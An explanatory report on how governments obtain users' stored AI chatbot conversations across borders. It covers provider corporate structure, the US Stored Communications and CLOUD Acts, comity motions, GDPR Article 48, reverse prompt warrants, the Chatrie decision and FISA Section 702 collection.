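# Provider Jurisdiction and Government Access to AI Conversations Across Borders

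## Chat records and the governments that can demand them

Companies that run AI chat services such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and the Chinese service DeepSeek keep records of much of what their users type. Governments ask for these records. Police may want them for a murder case, and a government that punishes people for their religion, politics or sexuality may want them too. The company and the user are often in different countries, so the outcome of a request depends on more than one country's law.

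Here, "provider" means the company that operates the service and holds the records, which may not be the company that trained the model. The provider's "home state" is the country whose law governs it as a company. The "user's state" is the country where the user lives or is a citizen, and these can be two different countries.

### What a chat service stores

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) illustrates what a large provider holds. OpenAI collects prompts, any files, images, audio and video the user uploads, and data from other services the user has connected. It also collects the user's name, contact details, date of birth and payment information. It logs the IP address, the date and time of each request, the device's type and identifiers, and a rough location (a precise one if the user allows it). A user who connects a phone's address book also shares details of people who may never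 have used ChatGPT. The service also carries facts about the user, called "memories", from one conversation into the next.

The law professor Theodore Christakis compared five chat services for a two-part study of chatbot privacy. His *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026) adds the model's replies to the list, along with the flags and scores that automated safety systems attach to a chat. Conversation data means prompts, uploaded files, replies, stored memories, and the related account and device records, but not the safety flags.

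A chat log reveals more than a search log because it usually contains the user's reasons for asking. A search engine records a few keywords, and an investigator has to guess at the reason for them. With a chat, "There's no guessing at what your thought process is", said Michael Price, a defence lawyer interviewed for *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026). The article describes a Missouri student whom police suspected of damaging 17 cars one night. At about 3:47 that morning he had told ChatGPT, more or less, what he had done, and later he asked it, "Is there any way they could know it was me".

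People also seem to tell chatbots things they would keep from other people. Christakis cites research in which users disclosed intimate matters to a chatbot at least as readily as to a person, and one study in which 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. He adds in the second part of his study (June 2026) that memory features, and agents that act on the user's behalf, turn a transcript into a long-term profile, so one demand can yield far more than one conversation. The law has not given these exchanges the same status as conversations with a doctor or lawyer. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York refused to treat a defendant's conversations with Claude as privileged.

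Legal systems commonly divide chat records into content and non-content data. Content is what the user and the model wrote, plus anything the user uploaded. Non-content data covers who the user is, when and where they used the service, and how they paid. US law generally sets a higher bar for obtaining content, and OpenAI requires a warrant or equivalent from American police before releasing it. A subpoena is enough for non-content data.

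Governments ask for non-content data more often than for content. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 224 non-content requests and 75 content requests, and it disclosed data in 62 of the 75. Anthropic received 20 non-content requests and 2 content requests in the same period. The numbers are small but growing fast. OpenAI received 57 non-content and 13 content requests in the second half of 2024, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 and 146 for the first half of 2026. Neither company's report for late 2025 breaks the requests down by country, so the reports don't show how many came from abroad.

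Non-content data can also put users at risk. A government that already has a screenshot of an anonymous conversation may need only the name on the account.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

If a Brazilian living in Lisbon uses an American chat service, the laws of Brazil, Portugal and the United States may all apply. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law*, an influential American summary of the subject, lists the grounds on which a state may make rules: conduct on its territory, conduct elsewhere that has or is meant to have a substantial effect within that territory, the activities of its nationals wherever they are, and some foreign acts against its security. Lawyers call this power prescriptive jurisdiction. Under international norms, this power is generally separate from a court's power over a particular defendant (Florey, 2026).

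A state's power to enforce its law is much more local than its power to make law or hear cases. A state may declare that its law covers every chatbot on earth, but its police may not seize disks from a data centre in another country without that country's consent. *Sovereignty, Territoriality, and the Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* traces how borders lost much of their force over the twentieth century as limits on lawmaking and the reach of courts, but much less as limits on coercion. Brown, in *Extraterritorial State Criminal Law Post Dobbs*, makes a similar point about American states that want to prosecute conduct beyond their borders: even where the statute validly reaches that far, obtaining the defendant, the documents and the witnesses often depends on the other state's help.

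So a government that wants a chat needs a foothold, some place where it can make refusal hurt. There are four.

A country has the most power over providers incorporated there, because a company exists under the law of the country that registered it. That country can fine the company, impose legal duties on its directors and ultimately dissolve it, and closing an office does not end these powers.

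Local staff and assets have a similar but weaker effect. A state can freeze a bank account or summon an employee even if the parent company is on another continent. Global providers acquire more local staff and assets as they grow. A privacy notice from Anthropic lists group companies in Ireland, Switzerland, France, Japan and Germany in addition to the American parent. Employees in a local sales office may be unable to retrieve anybody's chats, but a government can still use them to put pressure on colleagues abroad who can.

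A state has power over servers on its own soil, which gives it a way to reach the data stored on them. How much this helps depends on how the data is stored. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud*, an article written after a major 2018 US statute, distinguishes clouds that keep a customer's data in one chosen country from clouds that split it into pieces and keep moving them between data centres in different countries. Police who seize a server from the second kind of cloud may get only fragments of the data.

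A state has the least leverage over a provider whose only connection to the country is serving users there. The state can impose duties on anyone who offers a service on its territory, as the European Union did with the Digital Services Act, under which OpenAI's Irish company publishes reports on content moderation in the EU. It can also block the website. But a provider with nothing else in the country can ignore a fine or leave, depending on how much it wants the market.

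A government with power over a company can reach data the company keeps in another country. An old American legal text, the *Restatement (First) of the Conflict of Laws*, gives the example of a man who builds a dam in state X that floods land in state Y. If the court in Y can serve him with papers in Y, it may order him to stop the flooding, even though he can obey only by removing the dam in X. American courts came to use roughly the same reasoning to order companies to produce records that are held overseas but in the companies' "possession, custody or control".

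Scholars disagree about whether geography should matter this much. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* contrasts the views of Jennifer Daskal and Andrew Keane Woods. Daskal argued that global networks make territory a poor guide to who may obtain data, while Woods would still ask where the data is, where the company is based and what citizenship the people involved hold. The article itself argues that US law should treat requests for data abroad the same way wherever the cloud company has its headquarters. Woods's list seems more useful for describing where coercion works today.

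### Two different dangers

People debating foreign AI services often conflate two dangers. The first is that the provider's home government reads foreigners' chats. For example, the Chinese government might read what a French journalist asked DeepSeek, or the US government might read what she asked ChatGPT. The second is that a user's own government obtains chats held by a company abroad. For example, a gay man in a country that jails people for homosexuality might ask an American chatbot how to meet someone, and his local police might seek the transcript.

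In the first case, the government has all the power it needs over the provider but usually much less over the user, unless the user travels there, has family there or works on something that government cares about. In the second case, the police can easily arrest the man but lack power over the company.

Switching to a domestic provider reduces a user's exposure to foreign governments but makes the records easy for the user's own government to obtain. An at-risk user, meaning someone whom a government may punish for what a conversation reveals, may therefore be safer with a foreign company that has no office, staff or servers in the user's country. The same choice could be bad for an official who handles state secrets.

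The dangers can also combine, because the provider's home state can pass information from a chat to the user's state. Waldvogel and De Vynck report that in 2026 OpenAI told the FBI about a man in Brazil who had told the chatbot he wanted to hire someone to kill him and his 8-year-old son. The FBI passed the information to the Brazilian authorities, who arrested him. Few people would object in that case, but information could take the same path in cases where disclosure is harder to justify.

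A government with physical access to the user may not need the provider at all, and laws about foreign companies don't protect chats on an unlocked phone. Police got the Missouri student's messages from his phone, which he had agreed to let them search. Price thinks this kind of consent is often why chats turn up in criminal cases.

### One brand, several companies

The OpenAI company that provides a user's service depends on where the user lives. Under OpenAI's policy on government requests, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), people in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) or Switzerland get their service from OpenAI Ireland Limited, which operates under Irish law. Most other users get it from OpenAI OpCo, LLC, an American company. Irish police need a judicially authorised order under Irish law to get data from the Irish company. Governments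 elsewhere mostly have to go through the Irish or American authorities, though OpenAI reserves the right to make some exceptions.

The split predates the current policy. ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* covered the email in which OpenAI told European users about the change, due on 15 February 2024. The version of the request policy that OpenAI (2024) issued that July already included the split.

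Residence, not citizenship, decides which company a person deals with. An Iranian exile in Berlin is a customer of the Irish company, and a French citizen who moves to Morocco becomes a customer of the American one. Providers also group countries differently. Britain is outside the EEA, so OpenAI serves British users from the United States, whereas Anthropic's privacy policy of May 2026, as archived by ConductAtlas, makes an Irish company responsible for the data of users in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK.

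An Irish contract gives Irish courts a company they can issue orders to, and it brings in Irish and EU law. But OpenAI tells its European users that it processes and stores their data on servers outside the EEA, including in the United States. Governments use the same web portal to send requests for the Irish company and the one in San Francisco. The experts in ITPro's report doubted that the move ended American influence. Their doubt is reasonable, because an American court may ask whether the San Francisco company controls the records, regardless of which company is named in the contract.

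### Laws that forbid disclosure

The law can forbid a provider to hand data over as well as force it to. A blocking statute bars a company from giving data to a foreign government except by approved routes.

For chats held by American companies, the important law is section 2702 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code (2018). It bars companies that offer the public an "electronic communication service" or a "remote computing service" from knowingly disclosing the contents of the communications they store to anyone, with exceptions that include the user's consent and emergencies that threaten life. There is no exception for an ordinary foreign court order. In 2018 Congress added an exception for orders under an executive agreement, a pact that lets each country's authorities send orders directly to the other's providers. A government without such an agreement generally has to ask the United States for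 help and wait for an American warrant.

The ban is much looser for non-content data. A provider may not volunteer customer records to a "governmental entity", but the statute uses that term only for American federal, state and local bodies. It allows disclosure to anyone else, which includes foreign police. An American provider may therefore give them the name and payment details behind an account without involving an American judge, although nothing in the section requires it to.

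A blocking statute does not remove the other government's leverage over a provider. Suppose a provider has thirty employees in a country whose court orders it to produce a dissident's chats. Obeying would break American law, but refusing would leave those employees exposed to retaliation by the local government. In its 2018 findings, Congress acknowledged this conflict and its reverse, in which an American order requires disclosure of data that foreign law protects.

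It is uncertain whether section 2702 covers chatbots, since Congress wrote it in 1986 with other services in mind. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026) argues that it does. For over twenty years, courts have accepted that what passes between a browser and a website is an electronic communication, and they have treated search queries and text typed into web forms, which look much like chatbot prompts, as contents.

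The clause on remote computing services offers less certain protection. It protects contents only if the provider may not access them for purposes other than storage and processing, and Christakis found that all five services he studied train on consumer chats by default. A litigant could argue that the clause therefore doesn't cover a chatbot, which would leave only the other category to protect its chats. OpenAI and Anthropic don't argue this; both cite the same chapter of the code when they describe how they preserve data for the police. If a court held that the chapter doesn't apply, the Fourth Amendment would be a poor substitute. The digital-rights group EFF (2025) argues that the amendment already requires a warrant for chat logs, but it binds American authorities and would not stop a company from obeying a foreign one.

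### Four questions to ask of any case

1. Who operates the service? If an American company runs a model that a Chinese company trained, the American company has the chats. On a work account the employer may have them too, because OpenAI lets the administrators of business accounts read their members' content, and a government can approach the employer.
2. Where can a government coerce that company? The registered office is the place to start, followed by subsidiaries, staff, bank accounts and any market it could not bear to lose.
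3. Where does the data lie? A contract with a Dublin company is compatible with a server in Virginia, and each gives a different government something to hold.
4. Who is asking? A detective in the provider's home state can go to a local judge. An intelligence agency there may work under separate rules. A prosecutor in the user's state may have a treaty to rely on, or only the threat of blocking the service.

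## US criminal investigations and data stored abroad

American companies run most of the chat services that people use outside China, so an American judge often decides whether police may read a chat. An FBI agent who wants a German or Brazilian user's chats can apply to a US court and serve the order on the provider in the United States. The agent does not have to tell the user's government, and often nobody tells the user.

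The Stored Communications Act, part of a 1986 law on electronic privacy, bans providers from disclosing users' communications (section 2702) and lists the orders that override the ban for American investigators (section 2703).

### Which order reaches which data

| Order | What investigators must show | What they normally get |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Relevance to the investigation, usually without a judge's prior approval | Name, address, session times, IP addresses, length of service, means of payment |
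| Court order under section 2703(d) | Specific facts giving reasonable grounds to believe the data is relevant and material to a criminal investigation | The same, plus other non-content records such as detailed activity logs |
| Search warrant | Probable cause, sworn before an independent judge | All of the above, plus prompts, uploaded files and replies |

Normal practice is stricter than section 2703, which, read literally, lets investigators demand content with a subpoena once a provider has stored it for more than 180 days. McCutcheon (2024) calls the 180-day distinction unprincipled. In *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, Pell and Salgado (2026) want Congress to require a warrant for all content.

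A federal appeals court partly closed this gap in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), holding that people reasonably expect privacy in email that a provider stores for them, and that the Act is unconstitutional where it lets the government take content without a warrant. The ruling is binding in only four states, but large technology companies generally adopted the same standard as policy, and OpenAI followed them. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) finds the policy of xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, less clear. Under that policy, xAI asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

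In October 2025, *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025) reported the first publicly known federal warrant for ChatGPT data, based on newly unsealed papers from a court in Maine. Homeland Security Investigations agents were looking for the administrator of several child-abuse sites on the dark web, whom they knew only by a username. He had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and had shared some prompts and replies, including a prompt about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*.

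The warrant used that question to identify the account. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) recounts that the warrant specified the prompt, an approximate date of 18 April 2025 and the text of ChatGPT's answers. It demanded the user's names, credentials, session histories and IP addresses for that month. Brewster reports that it also sought his other conversations and payment details. OpenAI apparently complied by sending an Excel spreadsheet. Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (2025) notes that the public doesn't know what the spreadsheet contained.

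Fighting such a warrant is hard even for a defendant who knows about it. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) describes a securities-fraud defendant in Manhattan who argued that a warrant to OpenAI would expose his defence strategy. In June 2026 the judge refused to quash the warrant but left him free to claim privilege over particular items later.

### Does the Act cover chatbots?

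The Act applies to companies that provide either of two kinds of service. An "electronic communication service" lets its users send or receive electronic communications. A "remote computing service" offers the public storage or processing by electronic means. A chatbot resembles both but doesn't quite fit either definition.

The Act's legislative history, like the court decisions on websites and search queries, supports covering chatbots. Pell and Salgado read that history to mean that a prompt is the contents of a communication even if no second person receives it. Speakers at a 2026 panel, summarised by the law firm Perkins Coie, agreed that many chatbots probably fall into both categories. Brookings, the Washington think tank, lists OpenAI with Google and Verizon among the companies that the 1986 law covers.

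The government seems to agree that police need a warrant, but the evidence is thin. The affidavit behind the Maine warrant cites the parts of section 2703 that deal with both kinds of service. Pfefferkorn treats this as close to a concession, though she admits the agent may have copied the citations from an old template. The FBI also used a warrant to get a known suspect's Grok prompts from xAI, but that warrant is sealed, so its legal basis is unknown.

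A judge has since questioned whether the Act applies to ChatGPT. Victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are suing OpenAI in California, and the company asked the court to keep the shooter's ChatGPT logs sealed, citing the Act among its reasons. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December 2026. According to HeadTopics' *Judge Orders Release of ChatGPT Logs in Tumbler Ridge Shooting Case*, she found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applied to ChatGPT in this context. Other litigants will cite the ruling, but it concerned sealing in a civil case, where OpenAI had to justify secrecy, and doesn't settle what police need to obtain chat logs.

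Whether the Act covers chatbots matters most to foreigners. If it doesn't, its warrant rule doesn't apply, and an investigator could try to get the chats themselves with an ordinary grand-jury subpoena. An American could object under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, but a German in Berlin might not be able to. The government would also lose the use of the 2018 provision on data stored abroad, which covers the same two kinds of company. Pervaiz (2026) notes that the definitions also shape Section 702, the main US law on collecting foreigners' communications for intelligence purposes.

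### Microsoft's servers in Ireland

The 2018 provision grew out of a dispute over one email account. In December 2013, a magistrate judge in New York issued Microsoft a warrant for the account's contents after finding probable cause of a drug crime. Microsoft produced the records it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were in a data centre in Dublin. It had stored them there based on the country the customer gave when signing up, which it did not verify. Microsoft employees could have retrieved the emails from the United States.

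The government argued that a warrant under the Act works like a subpoena, because police order a company to hand over what it controls instead of entering a building themselves. On this view, a company controls its own servers wherever they are. Microsoft replied that warrants had always applied only within the United States and that Congress gave no indication in the 1986 text that it meant to change this.

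Two lower judges sided with the government, but the federal appeals court in New York ruled for Microsoft in July 2016. American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, so the judges had to decide where the relevant conduct took place. They saw the Act as a privacy law and held that the invasion of privacy would happen in Ireland, where Microsoft would seize the customer's emails. Judge Gerard Lynch agreed with the result but thought it was poor policy, because a customer could put email beyond the reach of a warrant by entering the wrong country on a form. He urged Congress to rewrite the law.

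Other courts declined to follow the decision. In a 2017 case in Philadelphia, a judge ordered Google to produce data that its system moved automatically between countries. The data might have moved again before a request reached any one foreign government, making the request useless. The judge reasoned that copying a file to California was not a seizure, and that any invasion of privacy would occur when American agents read it.

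The Supreme Court heard the Microsoft case in February 2018. In March, before the Court ruled, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which made the case moot by adding section 2713 to the Stored Communications Act. A provider must now produce content and records in its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States. The section does not mention the user's nationality.

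### Who controls the chats?

Congress didn't define "control". The term also appears in the rules on evidence in civil lawsuits, where American courts use two tests. Some courts ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the records, while others ask only whether it has the practical ability to get them. An American parent that fully owns a foreign subsidiary can usually satisfy both tests, so the choice between them rarely matters in that case. OpenAI's Irish contracts therefore give European users little protection from an order served in San Francisco.

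A foreign parent is harder to reach through its American subsidiary. Suppose a French company runs a chatbot from Paris and employs salespeople in New York. The New York subsidiary can't give its parent orders, and if its staff can't open the chat database, a court should find that it doesn't control the chats. But if New York engineers log in to the database every day to fix customers' problems, a court using the practical test could well order the subsidiary to produce the chats.

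Prosecutors could also serve the French parent directly, but whether an American court has jurisdiction over it is a separate question. The CLOUD Act did not change the rules on jurisdiction, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), a white paper defending the Act. Courts look at how far a company has deliberately aimed its business at the United States. In civil cases about websites, they have considered how interactive the site is, whether the company promotes it to Americans, and how much Americans use it. All of these factors would weigh strongly in favor of jurisdiction over a chatbot company with thousands of paying American subscribers. A company that blocks American users and has no American staff would probably fall outside the court's jurisdiction.

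If the French company has no American subsidiary or customers but rents its servers in Frankfurt from Amazon, Section 2713 can reach Amazon even if it can't reach the chatbot company. This is because Amazon is an American company that offers storage and processing to the public, and it runs the machines. Under 2017 Justice Department guidance, prosecutors should approach the business customer first where they can, and a host that holds only encrypted data without the key may have nothing readable to hand over. Still, a user who picks a European chatbot to avoid American courts should find out whose servers it runs on.

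### What protects a user outside the United States

The Stored Communications Act protects foreigners as well as Americans. In *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011), the federal appeals court for the western states held that the Act protected the Hotmail messages of an Indian citizen, which a company wanted for a lawsuit in Australia. An investigator seeking recent email therefore needs a warrant whether the account holder lives in India or the United States.

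The Constitution may give a foreign user living abroad no protection. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when American drug agents, working with Mexican police, searched a Mexican citizen's houses in Mexico without an American warrant. Chief Justice Rehnquist's opinion read "the people" in the amendment to mean members of the national community and others with enough connection to the country. The defendant's only connection was his presence in an American jail, where the authorities had taken him against his will a few days before the search.

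*Verdugo-Urquidez* concerned the search of a house in Mexico, but a foreigner's chat log may be on a server in Virginia. The foreigner could argue that the case doesn't apply because the search happens on American soil. This argument is reasonable but has had little success in the most similar cases. In 2016, a federal appeals court reviewing surveillance under Section 702 treated the foreign target's location abroad as decisive, even though the collection took place in the United States. A German who has lived in Chicago for ten years has a far stronger claim to Fourth Amendment protection than one who has never visited the United States.

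*Warshak* closed the 180-day gap by applying the Fourth Amendment. A user without Fourth Amendment rights is therefore protected only by the statute, which still contains the gap, and by the policies of the provider and the Justice Department. Both policies currently favour warrants, but either could change without a vote in Congress.

Such a user also has little remedy if investigators break the rules. When a search is unconstitutional, prosecutors usually can't use the evidence it produced. The Stored Communications Act does not bar evidence obtained by violating only the statute. A foreign defendant might be able to sue for damages but still have the chats used against them at trial.

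When agents apply for a warrant, they often don't know whose account it is, as in the Maine case. They therefore have good reason to meet the standard that an American suspect could enforce, which in practice helps foreigners too.

### A German user and the comity motion

The CLOUD Act created a motion, in section 2703(h), for providers facing an American order that conflicts with a foreign law. The motion is based on comity, the respect that one country's courts show for another's laws and interests. It does little for most Europeans.

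If the FBI suspects a German citizen in Berlin of defrauding Americans, it might serve a warrant for her chats on OpenAI's American company, even though OpenAI (2025) lists the Irish company as her provider. If OpenAI thinks that complying would break EU privacy law, it has 14 days to ask the court to quash or modify the warrant. To do so, it must reasonably believe two things. The first, a condition she easily meets, is that the customer is not a "United States person" (roughly, a citizen or permanent resident) and does not live in the United States.

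The second requirement is that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". A government qualifies only if it has an executive agreement with the United States in force and its own law gives providers a similar chance to object. Germany, Ireland and the EU have no such agreement, so the motion fails without the court considering European law, however clear the violation or large the fine. A motion concerning a user in London would have a better chance, because Britain's agreement took effect in 2022.

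Even for citizens of a qualifying government, the remedy is narrow. It is a motion that only the provider can file, and it covers only content, so it can't stop a demand for a name and IP address. The judge may grant it only after finding that disclosure would break the foreign law and that the interests of justice favour relief. In weighing those interests, the judge must consider the needs of the investigation, the foreign government's interest, the penalties the provider might face, the user's ties to the United States, and whether investigators could get the data in a less damaging way.

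OpenAI could still invoke the older comity doctrine that judges developed, which the CLOUD Act preserves for cases outside the new motion. The U.S. Department of Justice says it expects courts to apply a balancing test if the government insists on an order that conflicts with foreign law. The department also lists ways to avoid the conflict, such as narrowing the request, negotiating, or using a mutual legal assistance treaty.

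The precedents are unfavorable to providers. In a 1987 case about a French aircraft maker, the Supreme Court said that American courts can order disclosure even when it would violate foreign law. In 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that had refused to hand over records in an investigation of North Korean finance. The banks had argued that Chinese law required the request to go through Beijing. The court weighed China's interest but enforced the orders, partly because it doubted that Beijing would produce the records. German and Irish authorities have a better record of cooperation, which gives OpenAI a stronger case that the FBI should ask them first. But that argument would depend on a judge's discretion, while the statutory motion provides a defined procedure for qualifying governments.

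### Clarification or overreach

OpenAI would fear breaking Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which says that a foreign court's order to transfer or disclose personal data may be recognised or enforced only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Article 48 applies "without prejudice" to the GDPR's other grounds for transferring data, and much of the dispute is about that phrase.

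The European Commission told the Supreme Court in the Microsoft case that a foreign order doesn't by itself make a transfer lawful, but that another ground might, for example an important public interest that EU law recognises, such as fighting serious crime. In 2019 the EU's data-protection authorities took a stricter view. They thought a provider could rarely justify obeying an American warrant unless an international agreement supported it, except perhaps to protect someone's life. A provider's lawyers can't safely assume that the Commission's more flexible reading will prevail, and an unlawful transfer can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

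The U.S. Department of Justice answers that the CLOUD Act "simply clarified" existing law and gave investigators no new authority. Its argument is decent, since many American courts had rejected the Microsoft decision and companies had for decades produced foreign records that they controlled. The Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty with more than 60 parties at the time, requires each party to be able to order people in its territory to produce data in their possession or control. The white paper lists France, Ireland, Spain and Denmark among the countries that claim power over data stored abroad. The EU has since adopted rules, applying from August 2026, that let its police order data from providers serving the EU market, wherever the data is stored.

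"Clarified" still understates the change. The highest court to rule on the question had held that the Act did not reach data stored in Dublin, and the department's paper says that providers were refusing to produce data stored abroad as a result. After March 2018 they had to comply, which changed the law for Europeans whose email was stored in Ireland.

On 23 November 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent American diplomats a cable telling them to defend the CLOUD Act to foreign governments. According to Hindustan Times' *Rubio tells diplomats to defend law*, which credits Reuters with seeing the cable, Rubio blamed misconceptions about the Act for efforts to exclude American companies from sensitive projects. He cited French and EU rules for cloud buyers and a recent debate in Malaysia. He told diplomats to raise the matter before 19 December, to stress that judges and the Justice Department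 oversee requests, and to contrast the Act with Chinese law, which the cable described as giving companies no effective right of appeal.

The cable is right about the judges, since a warrant for content requires probable cause and a named crime, which are demanding conditions by most countries' standards. But European critics object mainly to an American judge making the decision. The European user usually gets no hearing, and the user's own government may never learn of the case.

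On 10 June 2025, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's director of public and legal affairs in France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American government without the French authorities' consent. He said he could not, and added that this had never happened. Microsoft would resist an unfounded request, he said, but would have to comply with a valid one. His answer concerned data that Microsoft had promised to keep in Europe, and it does not show how often American police want such data.

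### Warrants for everyone who typed a prompt

In the examples so far, investigators had a particular person or account in mind. With a reverse warrant, they start with a clue and ask a company to find the people who match it. If someone burns down a house, police might ask Google who searched for the address in the previous two weeks. Fortune (2026) describes how Pennsylvania investigators used search history in 2017 to identify a former prison guard as a suspect. With a reverse prompt warrant, investigators would ask OpenAI or Anthropic to identify every user who had typed a given question.

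Lawyers disagree about whether the Maine warrant was one of these. The Congressional Research Service says it may have been the first federal example, since the agents used a prompt to find an unknown person. Suarez and Mieczkowski class it as targeted, because the agents already had a suspect and wanted his account. The second description fits better, because very few people can have asked about Sherlock Holmes and Q around that date and received those exact replies. But as Pfefferkorn points out, if OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can presumably list all the accounts that used the same prompt. OpenAI's policy requires requests to "unambiguously identify" the accounts concerned, but no public case has tested whether the company would insist on this if a judge ordered otherwise.

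Government requests for user data can grow quickly, as they did for location data. Investigators use a "geofence" warrant to find out which phones were near a place at a given time. Google received about 9,000 such requests in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), and by 2021 they made up more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google later announced that it would move location data onto users' own devices.

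The Supreme Court considered geofence warrants in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police looking for the man who had robbed a credit union in Virginia asked Google for anonymised data on every phone within 150 metres during the hour around the robbery. They narrowed the list in stages until Google gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's. His lawyers warned that police could draw the same circle around a church or a political rally, according to Fritze (2026), *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data*.

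On 29 June 2026 the Court held by six votes to three that obtaining the data was a search under the Fourth Amendment. The government had relied on the "third-party doctrine", the 1970s idea that people lose their privacy in whatever they voluntarily give a company, such as their bank records. Justice Kagan's majority refused to apply it. The Court reasoned that Google collects people's movements as a consequence of their using their phones, so they don't really "share" them. Justice Gorsuch reached the same result on different grounds, regarding the location history as Chatrie's personal property, as Reason's *In Big Win for Fourth Amendment Advocates* (2026) explains.

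The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the lower court, so Chatrie may still lose. In 2024 a different appeals court held that a geofence warrant was a forbidden "general warrant", one that lets officers search until they find something.

*Chatrie* concerned location data, but parts of its reasoning apply well to chats. The Court compared location history to emails, documents and other private papers that people regard as their own even when Google stores them. A chat log resembles those papers more obviously than a record of movements does. Suarez and Mieczkowski would combine this reasoning with *Warshak*, which already protects the content of email. They add a free-speech argument from a 2023 case in which the Colorado Supreme Court said that judges must scrutinise a warrant for search queries with special care because searching is a form of expression.

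Before the *Chatrie* decision, Pfefferkorn predicted that no outcome would settle the matter for AI, because lower courts had read the Supreme Court's previous ruling on phone data narrowly. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, would prefer that Congress settle it. His draft statute would ban reverse searches by default and initially allow only geofence warrants, under strict conditions, so reverse prompt warrants would be prohibited.

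Reverse prompt warrants pose a particular risk to foreign users. Section 2713 has no geographical limit, so a demand for everyone who asked ChatGPT how to evade a certain sanction could return names from dozens of countries. Those users may have no Fourth Amendment rights, and most would never learn of the search. Their best chance of avoiding disclosure is for the provider to object to the whole warrant, which it can do on behalf of its American users without sorting users by nationality.

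## US intelligence collection from non-Americans

A search warrant requires a suspected crime, but intelligence agencies may want information from people who have broken no law, such as what a foreign ministry will offer in trade talks or who supplies a weapons programme. American law therefore gives these agencies separate ways to get data from providers. The most important one for foreigners is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008. It lets the government make an American provider hand over a foreigner's communications without evidence of a crime, and no judge has to approve that person as a target.

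Section 702 expired in June 2026, but collection continues under a court approval that lasts until March 2027.

### From the secret court to the chat log

FISA's original 1978 procedure is closer to a warrant than Section 702 is. It requires the government to show a judge probable cause to believe that each target is a foreign power or an agent of one. Under Section 702, the judge approves rules and the agencies pick the targets. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that the government doesn't need the court's approval for each target.

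The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges meet in secret and usually hear only the government's side, reviews the rules every year. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence (whose office is ODNI) send it a "certification" that describes the kinds of intelligence the agencies want and sets out how they will choose targets, handle what they collect and search it. The court checks these procedures against the statute and the Fourth Amendment. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) lists four topics the court has approved so far: foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since April 2025, the drug trade. In 2025 the court issued one denial and two approvals.

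Next, an agency chooses a target. Suppose an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA) wants to know Indonesia's plans for a trade negotiation and believes that an official in Jakarta drafts position papers with ChatGPT. The analyst must explain in writing, with facts, why the official is probably not American, is probably outside the United States, and is likely to have, receive or send intelligence that fits an approved topic. Because the test depends on what a person is likely to know, the official need not be a spy or a suspect, and a professor who corresponds with Indonesian ministers might also qualify. Justice Department lawyers later review every NSA targeting decision.

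The agencies may not target American citizens or permanent residents anywhere in the world, or anyone inside the United States. For example, they may target a French student at a Boston university only while she is outside the United States.

The government then serves the provider with a directive, an order to help with the collection, and identifies the target's account by a "selector" such as an email address or phone number. People also use these to sign up for chat services. The provider can challenge the directive before the surveillance court, and the government can ask that court to enforce it. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, a December 2026 article from the anoni.net community, notes that Apple lists photos, email and device backups among the data a FISA order can require. Chats stored on a provider's servers are similar to this material. Directives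 are secret, so outsiders don't know whether any has demanded chats.

Analysts at the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center can search the collected data, each agency under its own rules. A search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, whoever the search is about. The law also lets agencies search the data to vet foreigners who want to travel to the United States, so a visa applicant who was never a target could appear in the results because a target wrote about her.

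ODNI estimates 349,823 targets in 2025, about 20% more than the 291,824 in 2024. A target can be a person or a group, and the figure excludes people who only communicated with a target. By comparison, the parts of FISA that require a judge to find probable cause for each target covered about 606 targets in 2025.

### Which companies must help

Section 702 originally covered phone carriers, the two kinds of service in the Stored Communications Act, and any other "communication service provider" with access to communications in transit or in storage. In 2022 the surveillance court ruled that one company, which press reports described as a data-centre operator, fitted none of these categories. An appeals court agreed the following year.

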